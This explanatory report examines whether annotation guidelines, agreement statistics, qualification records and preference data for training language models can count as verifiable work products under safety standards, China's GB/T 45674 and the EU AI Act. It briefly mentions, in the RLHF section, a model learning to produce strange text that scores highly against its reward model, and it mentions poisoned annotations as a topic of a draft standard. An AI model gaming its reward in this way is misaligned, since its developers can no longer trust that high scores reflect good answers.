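# Human Annotation and Preference Data as Verifiable Work Products in the AI Lifecycle

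## What is a work product, and what human data goes into a language model?

Human annotation is writing, labelling, ranking or scoring data that a machine-learning system learns from. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns from a very large body of text that people wrote for other purposes. In a later stage, called post-training, its developers tune it on example answers, choices between answers, and scores that people called annotators produce for this purpose. Much of what users notice in the finished model, such as its tone or how readily it refuses requests, comes from what annotators wrote and chose.

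Functional safety deals with control systems whose malfunction can hurt people, such as brakes, railway signals or the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its standards require engineers to produce work products at each stage of development. A work product is a document, dataset or record that others can check against stated criteria. Annotation also produces records, since developers write instructions for annotators, test their skills and measure how often they agree. Whether those records can serve as work products, and what they would prove, depends on what safety engineers require of a work product and what role the labels play in a model.

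### How safety standards divide the work

The general standard is IEC 61508. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), follows a system through sixteen phases, from first concept to disposal. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, illustrates the first five with an imaginary pedestrian crossing. The engineers begin by describing the traffic, the road layout and the people who cross. They then set the boundary of the analysis, which might exclude collisions between two vehicles. Next, they analyse the hazards and write a statement of what can go wrong, which is that moving traffic and pedestrians head for the same piece of road at the same time. From this hazard statement they derive a requirement to keep the two apart in time or in space. In the fifth phase, they assign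 the requirement to something they can build, such as a signal-controlled crossing or a footbridge. Each phase builds on the output of the one before, so a mistake in the hazard statement carries into everything that follows.

Carmakers work to an adaptation, ISO 26262. Its part on production and operation has an annex that sets out the objectives, prerequisites and work products of each phase, where a work product is something the phase must produce. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) goes through the standard's lifecycle and identifies the sub-phases and work products that change when a vehicle contains a machine-learned component.

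The IEC standard requires so much documentation because it accepts evidence about how people worked in place of a measurement that nobody can make. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often. A mistake in a specification, however, is in every copy of the product and takes effect whenever the conditions for it arise. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, put a probability on such systematic failures, but it lets developers claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they have met all the requirements of the standard. Annotation is in much the same position, because a badly worded instruction affects every label that annotators produce under it, and no one has a failure rate for bad wording.

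Such evidence is worth little if only the people who produced it have examined it. The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) therefore provides for several kinds of check. An audit examines a process against its objectives. A confirmation review decides whether a work product gives "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to safety. An assessment concerns the system itself. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in the car industry, mentions independent safety assessors from certification bodies. IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of independence for assessors. IEC closed voting on the standard's third edition on November 13, 2026. That edition has new requirements on independence and more detailed ones on the competence of people.

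### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a work product meets the requirements set for it. Validation means checking that the requirements and the result serve the intended purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, takes both definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000. It defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that "specified requirements have been fulfilled", while its *validation* entry refers to requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The systems engineering reference SEBoK is briefer, defining verification as "The system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as "The right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

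If the signals at Fowler's crossing hold the traffic for exactly the twelve seconds in the specification, they pass verification. But if the specification assumed a brisk walker and there is a hospital beside the road, they fail validation, and timing the lights would not reveal this. Fowler sees a related problem in some rail and aviation standards, which he thinks focus on how reliably a safety function operates and neglect how much risk it would remove even if it never failed.

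IEC 61508 also schedules verification and validation differently. Verification has its own clause, separate from the sixteen phases. Validation is one of the phases, and planning for it is another phase that comes before anyone builds the system. The people who will judge the result therefore have to say how they will judge it before they know what it will look like.

Nobody wrote these standards for chatbots, and most language models fall outside their scope, though ISO/IEC 5338 extends the lifecycle idea to AI systems in general. ISO 26262 also covers hazards from malfunction and expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does when everything works as designed. A language model that gives bad advice may be working as designed, because it learned from labels that rewarded bad advice. Annotation can borrow the standards' discipline about records, but its records need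 to cover the question of purpose more carefully than a brake controller's do.

### Four tests for a verifiable work product

Neither standard lists the following tests in one place, but they condense what both ask for. A work product is verifiable if:

1. it has an identity and a version number;
2. its acceptance criterion, the condition for pass or fail, was in place before anyone examined it;
3. someone who did not make it can check it;
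4. a checker can trace it back to a requirement and forward to the trained model.

Versions matter because instructions to annotators change during a project. The same file may contain labels from March and May that were made under different rules. ISO uses the term "baseline" for an approved version of a set of work products from which all later changes start. An annotation project can create a baseline by freezing the instructions and labels together.

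The criterion must be set in advance because IEC's rule on conformance requires developers to demonstrate that they have satisfied each relevant requirement "to the required criteria specified". If a team measures how often its annotators agree before deciding what level is good enough, it can always choose a level that its annotators have already met.

An outsider needs more than a summary to check a record. To verify a reported agreement figure of 85 per cent, for example, they need the individual labels so that they can recompute it. The record must also trace back to a requirement, or there is nothing to check it against. Tracing the record forward is harder because of how developers use the labels.

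### One prompt through post-training

A user might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding.

An annotator first writes a demonstration, an example answer for the model to imitate. For a question about an unsafe drug combination, the demonstration advises against it, explains why and refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist. Developers collect many demonstrations and train the model to reproduce them. The record consists of the prompt and the answer, and a reviewer who knows some pharmacology can check whether the answer is right.

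Next, the model writes two answers to the prompt. Answer A is short and warns about bleeding. Answer B is longer and warmer, and tells the user that an occasional tablet does no harm. An annotator reads both and picks A. Records of such choices are called preference data, and they contain much less information than demonstrations. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual format, in which a record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, with no way to mark a tie. *RENEW* (2026) uses another format, in which 0 or 1 marks the preferred option and 0.5 marks two equally good ones. If the instructions allow ties but the file cannot store them, somebody has to decide what happens to those judgments, and that decision should be recorded. Neither format records why the annotator preferred an answer.

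These choices can come from models and programs as well as people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names expert raters, AI feedback (a model's judgment in place of a person's) and task verifiers, such as a program that tests whether a piece of code runs.

From the preference data developers train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer and gives each answer a score. Its usual basis is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from two items with hidden strengths, p_A and p_B, both greater than zero. The probability that a judge prefers A is A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), allows the score r to take any value, positive or negative. Dividing above and below by exp(r_A) then gives the Bradley-Terry formula in its common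 form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. This means that about 73 annotators in 100 are predicted to prefer answer A, the warning. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. A reward score on its own therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good, and an acceptance criterion such as "reward above 1" would be meaningless.

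Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* identifies this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that A will be chosen with probability 0.73. A label in favour of A then widens the gap with a force of 0.27, which is one minus that probability, while a label in favour of B narrows it with a force of 0.73. At that gap, one mistaken label for B cancels nearly three correct labels for A.

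Random errors at least partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a shift that affects many annotators does not. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. If a sentence in the instructions about "friendly, complete answers" changes the split to 60 against 40, the gap drops to ln(60/40), or about 0.4, and the reward model does not record the cause. The model also cannot distinguish 100 unsure annotators from two confident groups who disagree, because the formula treats every choice as a noisy measurement of one underlying strength. The formula also assumes that preferences can be ranked, so if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

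The last step is the policy update. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts, which here is the language model that writes answers. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, typically PPO or its variant GRPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, because otherwise it may learn to produce strange text that scores highly. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an answer that is twenty times as likely under the updated model as under the reference copy loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, so a score of 1.5 becomes 1.2. The whole procedure, from human preferences to the updated model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular alternative, DPO, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs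 without a separate reward model, so a checker has one fewer intermediate product to examine.

During the policy update, the model produces answers that no annotator has read, and the reward model scores them by extrapolating from human labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls that inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". This makes the forward trace hard. A checker can establish which version of a preference file trained a reward model, and which release that reward model scored answers for, but nobody can trace a single choice between A and B into the parameters of the finished model.

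### Four candidate records and two questions

Annotation projects commonly keep four kinds of record that might meet the tests.

| Record | What it holds | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling guideline | Rules and examples that tell annotators how to label | The requirement behind it, and labels made under that version |
| Agreement report | Statistics on how far annotators gave the same item the same label | A threshold set beforehand, and the individual labels |
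| Qualification record | Who the annotators were, and what training and tests they passed | The pass mark, and the difficulty of the task |
| Quality-control record | Results on items with trusted labels, and how disputes ended | An error limit, and the corrections that followed |

The last two closely resemble work products in ordinary safety work. Eclipse S-CORE's *Workproducts*, a list from an automotive software project, includes a "training path" as evidence that the project manages competence. It also includes a quality report, which must identify the activity behind the information, the collection date, the data source, the quality criteria and any measurements. Both entries are still drafts, but a labelling team could use the quality report's fields almost unchanged. The project compiles its safety case, an argument that the product is safe, from such work products.

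Questions about such records concern whether the team followed its procedure and whether the labels measure what they should. Audits in ISO's sense and most verification address the first question, while validation addresses the second.

The ibuprofen prompt shows that an audit of the procedure may not reveal whether the labels are right. A guideline might tell annotators to choose the more helpful answer without mentioning that they should check medical claims. If the annotators have passed their tests, nine in ten of them prefer the warm but mistaken answer B, and the quality-control log is complete, an auditor would find no fault with the procedure, even though the labels measure how reassuring an answer sounds. A pharmacist might instead label the same prompts alone, with no written guideline or log. Her labels may well be right, but a checker who has only the file couldn't tell whether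 they are.

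## What do standards and laws already require of labelled data?

Two international standards include labelling in the lifecycle of an AI system. China has a national standard specifically for generative AI annotation, and the EU's AI Act requires certain developers to document their labelling. The Chinese standard is by far the most detailed, and it comes closest to treating annotation records as work products that an auditor can pass or fail.

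### Labelling in the AI lifecycle

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338:2023) adapts two older lifecycle standards, one for systems and one for software. It leaves some processes unchanged, such as infrastructure management, and adds AI guidance to others, such as project planning. A few processes are new, and two of these, knowledge acquisition (clause 6.4.7) and AI data engineering (clause 6.4.8), concern human input.

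ISO/IEC 5338 lists data labelling as an activity of AI data engineering, which supplies data to models that learn from it. The same clause covers data lineage and provenance, which a checker needs to trace a label to its origin. Knowledge acquisition means finding and refining knowledge and converting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can process. It matters most for heuristic models, whose rules people write by hand, such as a pharmacist's rule that patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen.

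Building a chatbot involves both written knowledge and data. The labelling guideline is written knowledge for annotators, and the preference file they produce under it is data. ISO/IEC accept that every model needs both, and in a note to one of their definitions they describe knowledge acquisition as an important component of machine learning too. But their sequence for machine-learning models goes straight from model requirements to data engineering. A developer who followed it literally would document the labels carefully but might treat the guideline as secondary.

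The conformance rule offers some protection, because a developer must carry out every process in the standard or justify and document leaving out any that is irrelevant to the system. A developer who leaves out knowledge acquisition must therefore give a checker a written reason.

Developers often buy labelled data from outside suppliers, and the standard's clause on acquisition says that contracting and acceptance of datasets is "very difficult to formalize". It adds that a buyer may need further development or retraining to keep an accepted dataset in line with its requirements. Those requirements can change as unforeseen situations come up. A pass mark set before the first batch of labels may therefore be wrong for a later batch, so the record has to link each pass mark to the version of the requirements it was set for.

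### Where preference data falls

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality, covers labelling in more detail. Its fourth part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), sets out a process framework. In the final draft, the framework's outcomes include approval to use the data in a project and "data quality work products", such as measurement results and failure reports. The principles call for measurements against specified targets, checks at each stage, and protection of annotators' health and well-being.

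The series defines data quality as the data meeting "the organization's requirements for a specified context". Under that definition, a company that requires little of its labels can have high-quality data. The mention of context still allows for validation, because a preference file good enough for tuning a chatbot's tone may be useless for tuning its medical advice.

Clause 8 of the published ISO/IEC standard covers labelling in about four pages, roughly in the order of a labelling project. It starts with labelling specifications, participants' roles and tools, moves on to setting up, assigning and controlling tasks, and ends with checking the quality of the results and revising them. Most of these steps have an obvious matching record, such as the guideline for the specification and the quality-control log for the last two steps. No heading in the clause refers to agreement between annotators,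 but the standard's list of abbreviations includes "acceptance quality limit", a factory inspection term for the worst defect rate that a buyer will tolerate over a series of batches.

Reinforcement learning has its own clause, clause 11, which is about half as long. In textbook reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, such as a game, and the environment returns a reward. Developers record what happened, and nobody labels anything. The headings of clause 11 are consistent with this, since they include data recording but not labelling. The standard's scope likewise mentions labelling under supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and lists reinforcement learning separately.

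Despite its name, RLHF starts with a supervised step, in which a reward model learns from annotators' choices. Those choices are labels in the ordinary sense, so the most natural reading is that clause 8 applies to the collection of preferences and clause 11 to the later policy update. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, so it would come under clause 8 alone.

No heading covers the handover of the reward model from the first stage to the second. A developer who applied both clauses would still have to record that handover separately, or the forward trace would have a gap between the two stages.

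### China's rules for annotation staff and their records

Preference data fits easily into China's standard because that standard was written for generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025, is a security specification for annotating generative AI data and has been in force since November 1, 2025. The "T" in its number marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

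Pressure to comply comes through a companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers generative AI services as a whole and repeats the main duties on annotation. Its introduction lists the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion as one of the standard's uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), and doubts that China can enforce the more stringent measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

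GB/T 45674 distinguishes two kinds of annotation by form. Fine-tuning annotation pairs a prompt with a response, and corresponds to demonstrations. In preference annotation, annotators score or rank by preference either several responses to the same prompt or a positive and a negative example. According to a note, negative examples teach the model, through reinforcement learning or similar methods, to produce such responses less often. Independently of form, the standard also divides annotation by purpose into functional annotation, which teaches the model to do tasks, and safety annotation, which makes its responses safer. An organiser has to write separate guidelines for each purpose.

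Each guideline must cover at least the goal of the labelling, the data format, the method and the quality indicators. It must also explain, with examples, how to recognise a wrong label. The organiser chooses the indicators and their values.

The standard divides the staff into four roles:

- executors do the labelling;
- reviewers control its quality;
- arbitrators settle disputes between executors;
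- supervisors watch over the whole activity and spot-check the work of the others.

All of them must be trained and then pass an examination before they may work. The examination covers the relevant law, the guideline, the labelling tool, recognising safety risks and handling data, and the organiser keeps a record of it. Staff retake it periodically and whenever the guideline undergoes a major change, and the organiser suspends or removes those who fail. Retesting after guideline changes is sensible, since a pass in March is little evidence that someone knows rules introduced in May. However, the standard sets no pass mark or minimum difficulty, so even a complete qualification record may not show whether the person could judge a question on drug interactions.

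Within one task, the executor and the reviewer must be different people. At least one reviewer must approve each item of safety annotation. For functional annotation, the organiser manually checks a sample from each batch, has inaccurate items relabelled, and voids the entire batch if the sample contains illegal or harmful content. The standard does not specify the sample size, which determines how many problems the check can find.

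When someone corrects a label, the log must show who made the original label, who corrected it, when each did so, and the content before and after. Another reviewer then checks the corrected label before it goes into the archive. An outsider can use the log to reconstruct what happened to an item and to see whether one annotator accounts for most of the corrections. The required fields don't include the guideline version or the reason for the correction. A checker could infer the version from the times if the organiser has kept dated copies of the guideline. But without a recorded reason, the checker couldn't tell whether the original label was a slip of the mouse or a misunderstanding that affects many other labels.

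For safety annotation, the standard requires the organiser to void a batch if more than 5 per cent of its items fail the safety check. A batch of 2,000 items must therefore be voided if 101 or more fail.

The wording is looser than this example suggests, because it compares the failures with the total volume of safety annotation without specifying that this means the batch total. If it meant the total for a whole dataset of 50,000 items, the limit would be 2,500, and every item in a batch of 2,000 could fail without reaching it. That is very unlikely to be the intention, but it would help for an organiser to write down which total applies before the first batch arrives.

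The criterion also depends on what reviewers count as a failure. Rejecting the 101st item wastes the work of everyone who labelled the batch, which gives the organisation a reason to be lenient near the limit.

### How an auditor reaches a pass or a fail

Clause 9 of GB/T 45674 sets out how to audit the standard's requirements for the labelling platform, the guidelines, the staff and the checking of results. For each of these, it lists what the auditor examines and the results to expect. The verdict is "meets the requirements" if every expected result is present and "does not meet the requirements" otherwise. The buyer of the data or an outside assessor can use the clause to decide on acceptance. Few documents about annotation come this close to the way functional safety treats a work product.

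Much of the audit consists of reading records. The auditor compares examination records with the list of people at work, looks for arbitration records, and uses the task records to find anyone who reviewed a task they had also labelled. The auditor also tests the platform directly by performing some typical operations and checking whether the system logs them accurately, which is better evidence than a policy document about logging.

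The standard is vaguer about the labels themselves. It requires the auditor to check whether functional data is accurate, objective, diverse and useful, but doesn't specify how many items to read or how many faults to allow, so two competent auditors could easily disagree. The companion standard, in CSET's translation, is more specific about records. Assessors examine at least ten sets of task records and execution logs to confirm that different people did the labelling and the review, and they look for a record of manual review for each safety item. They can establish from these records that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer read the item attentively.

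Clause 8 recommends that safety annotation make up at least 3 per cent of all annotation, and under clause 9 the auditor must examine the percentage. But the verdict depends only on the list of expected results, which omits the percentage, so a dataset with 1 per cent can pass. This is consistent with the Chinese wording of clause 8, which uses the term for "should" rather than "shall". A buyer who wants the 3 per cent as an acceptance criterion has to put it in the contract.

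### From the draft to the final standard

The committee behind the standard published a draft for comment in April 2024 that recommended a share of at least 30 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the final version (the draft is translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the draft's share applied only to fine-tuning annotation and the final version's applies to all annotation. But for a project with a million fine-tuning items and no other annotation, the recommended number of safety items fell from 300,000 to 30,000.

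The final version also recommends at least 200 safety items for each of 31 types of risk, or 6,200 items if each addresses one risk. For datasets of up to about 207,000 items, this is stricter than the recommended 3 per cent. Small projects therefore lost less from the change than large ones.

| Subject | 2024 draft | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety annotation | 30 per cent of fine-tuning annotation | 3 per cent of all annotation |
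| Separation of roles | Nobody holds two roles in a task | The executor and the reviewer must differ |
| Manual checking of results | Reviewers check samples | Staff who did not work on the batch check it, for example by sampling |
| New training and examination | Periodically | Periodically, and after major rule changes |
| Disputed item that the arbitrator does not approve | Back for labelling again | Back for labelling again, or discarded |
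| Audit of staff | Records, interviews and questions | Records |
| Verdict of the audit | No rule for reaching one | Pass only if every expected result is present |

The looser separation of roles matters most in disputes. The draft barred an arbitrator from any other role in the task. The final text forbids only being both executor and reviewer, so as far as that clause goes, an executor could arbitrate a dispute about their own label. The rule on manual checking, however, became stricter. Batches are now checked by people who did not work on them, who are better placed to notice a habit the whole team shares.

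Under the draft, assessors would have picked annotators at random, questioned them about the guideline and looked at their work. They would also have sampled the entire corpus, by hand and with software, to find its pass rate, but the draft did not state what pass rate was enough. The final version has clear verdicts, but its audit of staff relies on documents that the organiser supplies. If an annotator had forgotten the guideline since passing the examination, an interview would probably have revealed it, but the examination record would not.

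Neither version explains these changes. The draft named three drafting organisations, while the final standard lists about forty, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which build models that the rules apply to.

An example in the appendix also changed, which bears on what the standard means by a preference. In both versions, a user about to travel to Beijing asks for an introduction to the city, and the positive example is a long, friendly description. The draft's negative example was a short, bland reply that was accurate but less helpful. The final version replaces it with a reply that advises the user to go to Nanjing instead, and adds a note identifying the clause this reply violates.

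The new pair is easier to verify because a checker can trace its label to a written requirement. The final version's other pairs are of the same type. One negative example gives addresses for pirated software, and another gives instructions for building a perpetual-motion machine. But annotators spend much of their time on pairs where both answers are acceptable and one is somewhat better, and the final version no longer has an example of that type.

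### Disagreement and the meaning of safety

GB/T 45674 doesn't specify a statistic for agreement between annotators. When several executors label the same item differently, the arbitrator makes and records the final decision. The standard doesn't require more than one executor to label any item, so an organiser can avoid most disagreement by assigning each item to one person. The project would then have few disputes on file, and an auditor couldn't tell whether this was because the guideline was clear or because nobody had compared two people's labels.

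Discarding disputed items, which the final version allows, also hides disagreement. If executors split over 300 items in a batch of 5,000 and the arbitrator discards them all, the remaining 4,700 look unanimous, and a reward model trained on them has no examples of the questions that people found hard. A checker could count the discarded items from the arbitration record, provided that the organiser keeps it with the dataset.

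The standard takes its list of risks from the companion standard, which has 31 types in five groups in CSET's translation. The first group, violations of "the socialist core values concept", includes harm to the national image, incitement to subvert state power, and the promotion of terrorism or violence. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as infringement of intellectual property, violations of individual rights, and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information. CSET say the draft's idea of safety and security includes censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule, and note that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

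The controls work the same way for all 31 types. A reviewer approves every item, the log records each correction and the 5 per cent limit applies, whether the guideline tells annotators to reject criticism of the government or instructions for self-harm. An auditor can verify with equal confidence that the labels conform in either case. The audit does not address whether a model trained on those labels is safe in a sense that its users would accept, which is a matter of validation. Developers elsewhere who borrow the Chinese controls, many of which are good, would need to supply and defend their own list of risks.

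### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU, by contrast, imposes broad legal duties with few instructions. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Davenport (2025) sets out its provisions in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Developers must have data governance practices that suit the system's intended purpose and cover annotation and labelling, among other operations. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors" in view of that purpose.

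The phrase about errors assumes that someone can recognise one. This is feasible when the label concerns a drug interaction, but it is much less clear what would count as an error in a choice between two polite refusals, and the Article doesn't define the term.

A less conspicuous item in the same list may do more for preference data. It requires developers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". If the team in the ibuprofen example had written down that its labels were supposed to measure medical soundness, it could have tested that assumption. This requirement comes closer than any other current or forthcoming rule on labelled data to requiring validation of the labels themselves.

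Annex IV requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, the training datasets, their provenance and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and the labelling procedures, for example for supervised learning. The description of procedures could be only a page long. The Annex does not expressly require agreement figures, examination records or correction logs, although a careful authority might ask for them to check the description.

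Most chatbots are outside the high-risk category. A separate chapter on general-purpose AI models covers their underlying models. Its duties began to apply in August 2025 and require less on labelling. Annex XI lists the documentation a developer must prepare. The entry on data covers its type and provenance, the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected it, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. The entry omits labelling, which Annex IV mentions by name. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, a further section requires a description of adaptations to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. Preference data is relevant to this description, but a developer could describe the method without giving any details of the annotators.

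The voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Its documentation form includes the methods and resources a signatory used to annotate data. The form is for the authorities, who can request it, while the public receives only a separate summary of the training content. The Code largely leaves the level of detail to the signatory and sets no acceptance criterion for the annotation.

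A company may also build a high-risk tool on a general-purpose model that somebody else trained. When developing a high-risk system involves no training, Article 10 applies its data requirements only to the test data. How far the duties extend to the original developer's preference data is debatable, and the company that builds the tool is unlikely to have seen that data.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

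### The European dataset standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from Article 10. These are European standards that the Commission requests in support of a law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Authorities can rebut that presumption, but they bear the burden of proof.

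The standard for datasets, prEN 18284, is a draft. Work on it began in September 2024, and it will define metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Davenport, who convenes the working group, outlined the June 2025 version, which had a clause on data annotations separate from the one on raw data. The annotation clause had subsections on deliberately poisoned annotations and on removing bias from annotations. A companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, made the same separation. This structure is promising because labels can be biased even when the raw text has no faults.

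Both drafts were still under development a year later, in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The standard on quality management, EN 18286, had already been published. Developers therefore have a finished European standard for running a quality system under the Act, but not yet one for what that system should require of labels. On November 27, 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for these standards to be developed more openly.

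Europe has one finished standard with a clause on labelling. In May 2025 the standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a European standard without modification, and CEN's rules oblige the national bodies of 34 countries to adopt it. Chinese experts led the drafting, and in November 2026 Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*, a news item based on Chinese state television, presented the standard as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in more than thirty European countries. The number of countries follows from CEN's membership rules and does not measure how many assessors use the standard.

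Adoption as a European standard also doesn't confer a presumption of conformity, which under the Act depends on a listing in the Official Journal. A developer who labels data according to clause 8 can offer the records as evidence of good practice, but still has to argue from the wording of Article 10 that they are enough.

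## How do safety engineers argue that labels are good enough when a right answer exists?

Safety engineers write an assurance argument to show that their evidence is sufficient. They divide a safety claim into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can settle each one, and they state their assumptions. An assessor can then object to a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the records as a whole. Vehicle cameras are a good example because each label describes something that either is or isn't in the picture.

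### The track detector of a driverless train

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) sets out part of such an argument for a driverless regional train. The train's track detector marks each pixel of a camera image 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it doesn't. It learns from images in which every pixel already has a correct value, so each label is a mask covering the whole image.

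The method starts from a list of "AI safety concerns", which are known ways a machine-learned component can become unsafe. Inaccurate data labels are one of them. For each concern, the engineers set goals that, if met, would show they have it under control. They then turn the goals into requirements that a checker can judge true or false. For inaccurate labels, they set three goals and five requirements.

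| Goal | Requirement | What the team has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| A sound labelling process | Labelling follows established quality guidelines | The guidelines |
| | Annotators take a test on the labelling guideline | The questions and the pass mark |
| Measured accuracy and effect | A person inspects more than x per cent of the labels | x |
| | Corrupted labels change the model's performance by no more than ε | ε, and the type of corruption |
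| Automatic error detection | The team revises or removes every image that scores below v on an automatic check | v, and the check |

The guideline has to come first because "track" is ambiguous. One annotator may mark only the metal rails while another marks the entire structure, including the sleepers and the ballast. Suppose the structure covers 10,000 pixels and the rails cover 1,500 of those. Intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of how well two masks match, divides the area they share by the total area they cover together. Here it is 1,500 / 10,000, or 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet both annotators have worked carefully, and inspecting more of their masks wouldn't help until somebody defines "track".

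The right definition depends on how the train uses the mask. If it checks the mask for obstacles, a branch between the rails matters, but the narrow definition excludes it. Whether a definition suits its use is a question of validation. None of the five requirements tests this directly, although Schnitzer and colleagues advise teams to refine their labelling procedures with domain experts.

If everyone at a labelling company adopts the narrow reading, the labels will contain a systematic error. In the train argument, the goal is to eliminate systematic errors but only to control random ones, which neural networks tolerate better. Researchers don't yet know exactly how wrong labels affect a network, so one of the requirements is to measure the effect.

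A team can meet the inspection requirement by reporting that people have reviewed x per cent of the data, whatever the reviewers found. Suppose inspectors review just over 10 per cent of 20,000 images, find that half of the masks are faulty, and correct them. The team has met a 10 per cent requirement, but about 9,000 of the remaining images probably have faulty masks too. Adding a limit on the errors found, like the 5 per cent in China's rule on safety annotation, would fix this.

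### Testing how much wrong labels matter

The fourth requirement is the most interesting because it connects the labels to the behaviour of a model. The team takes a dataset with accurate labels and makes a copy in which it deliberately corrupts them, for example by shifting the edges of the masks. It trains the same type of model on each version, and runs both models on a separate test set with accurate labels. The requirement is:

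|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε

F_acc is the model trained on accurate labels, F_inacc is the model trained on corrupted labels, and D_test is the test set. PI is a performance indicator, here the mean IoU between a model's masks and the correct ones. If the models score 0.90 and 0.86, the gap is 0.04, which passes if the team has set ε at 0.05.

The test lets engineers study one kind of error at a time, but it produces evidence about two models built only for the test. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result applies to the real model only if the training set-up is the same, including the architecture and initial weights. The datasets must also be alike in other respects, such as weather, and large enough for a statistically significant result.

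The formula has two further limits. It uses an average, so a gap of 0.04 could mean every image loses 0.04 or one image in twenty loses 0.8. The second would be far more dangerous if those images were all of level crossings. The formula also covers only the corruption the team thought of. A model that tolerates ragged edges may still fail if annotators leave out the track wherever snow covers it.

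The test also doesn't measure how many errors the real labels contain, so the team needs the inspection for that. If inspectors find shifted edges in 3 per cent of masks, and the model passed with shifted edges in 10 per cent, the team has a margin it can defend. The inspection report would have to include the error rate, which isn't part of the requirement as written.

The paper sets no values for x, ε, v or the pass mark. No threshold suits all uses, so a team of safety, AI and domain experts has to choose and justify its own. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that firm thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, since the component's effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. They don't claim that their metrics are sufficient evidence, or that the method estimates the probability of harm. The train case is best read as a template that a team still has to turn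 into a complete argument.

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* gives figures for labelling and checking images for a road lane detector. Two independent annotators label each image, a third labels a random 10 per cent, and other suppliers recheck 20 per cent. The paper states that these percentages are arbitrary and that a real project should derive them from a calculation of statistical significance. Its invented example of an independence check is more useful. In that example, an analysis finds that the second set of labels is the first set shifted by a constant distance. The two sets would agree closely, but the agreement would be worthless as evidence because someone had most likely copied the labels.

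### Deriving label requirements from hazards

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the hazards of the vehicle or device and works down to the data. In the third of its six stages, data management, the team writes requirements for the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of its data.

One of its examples shows how a safety requirement determines what a label means. A car has to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and the requirement defines a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway. If annotators marked the middle of the body instead, the labels alone might use up half of the allowed error.

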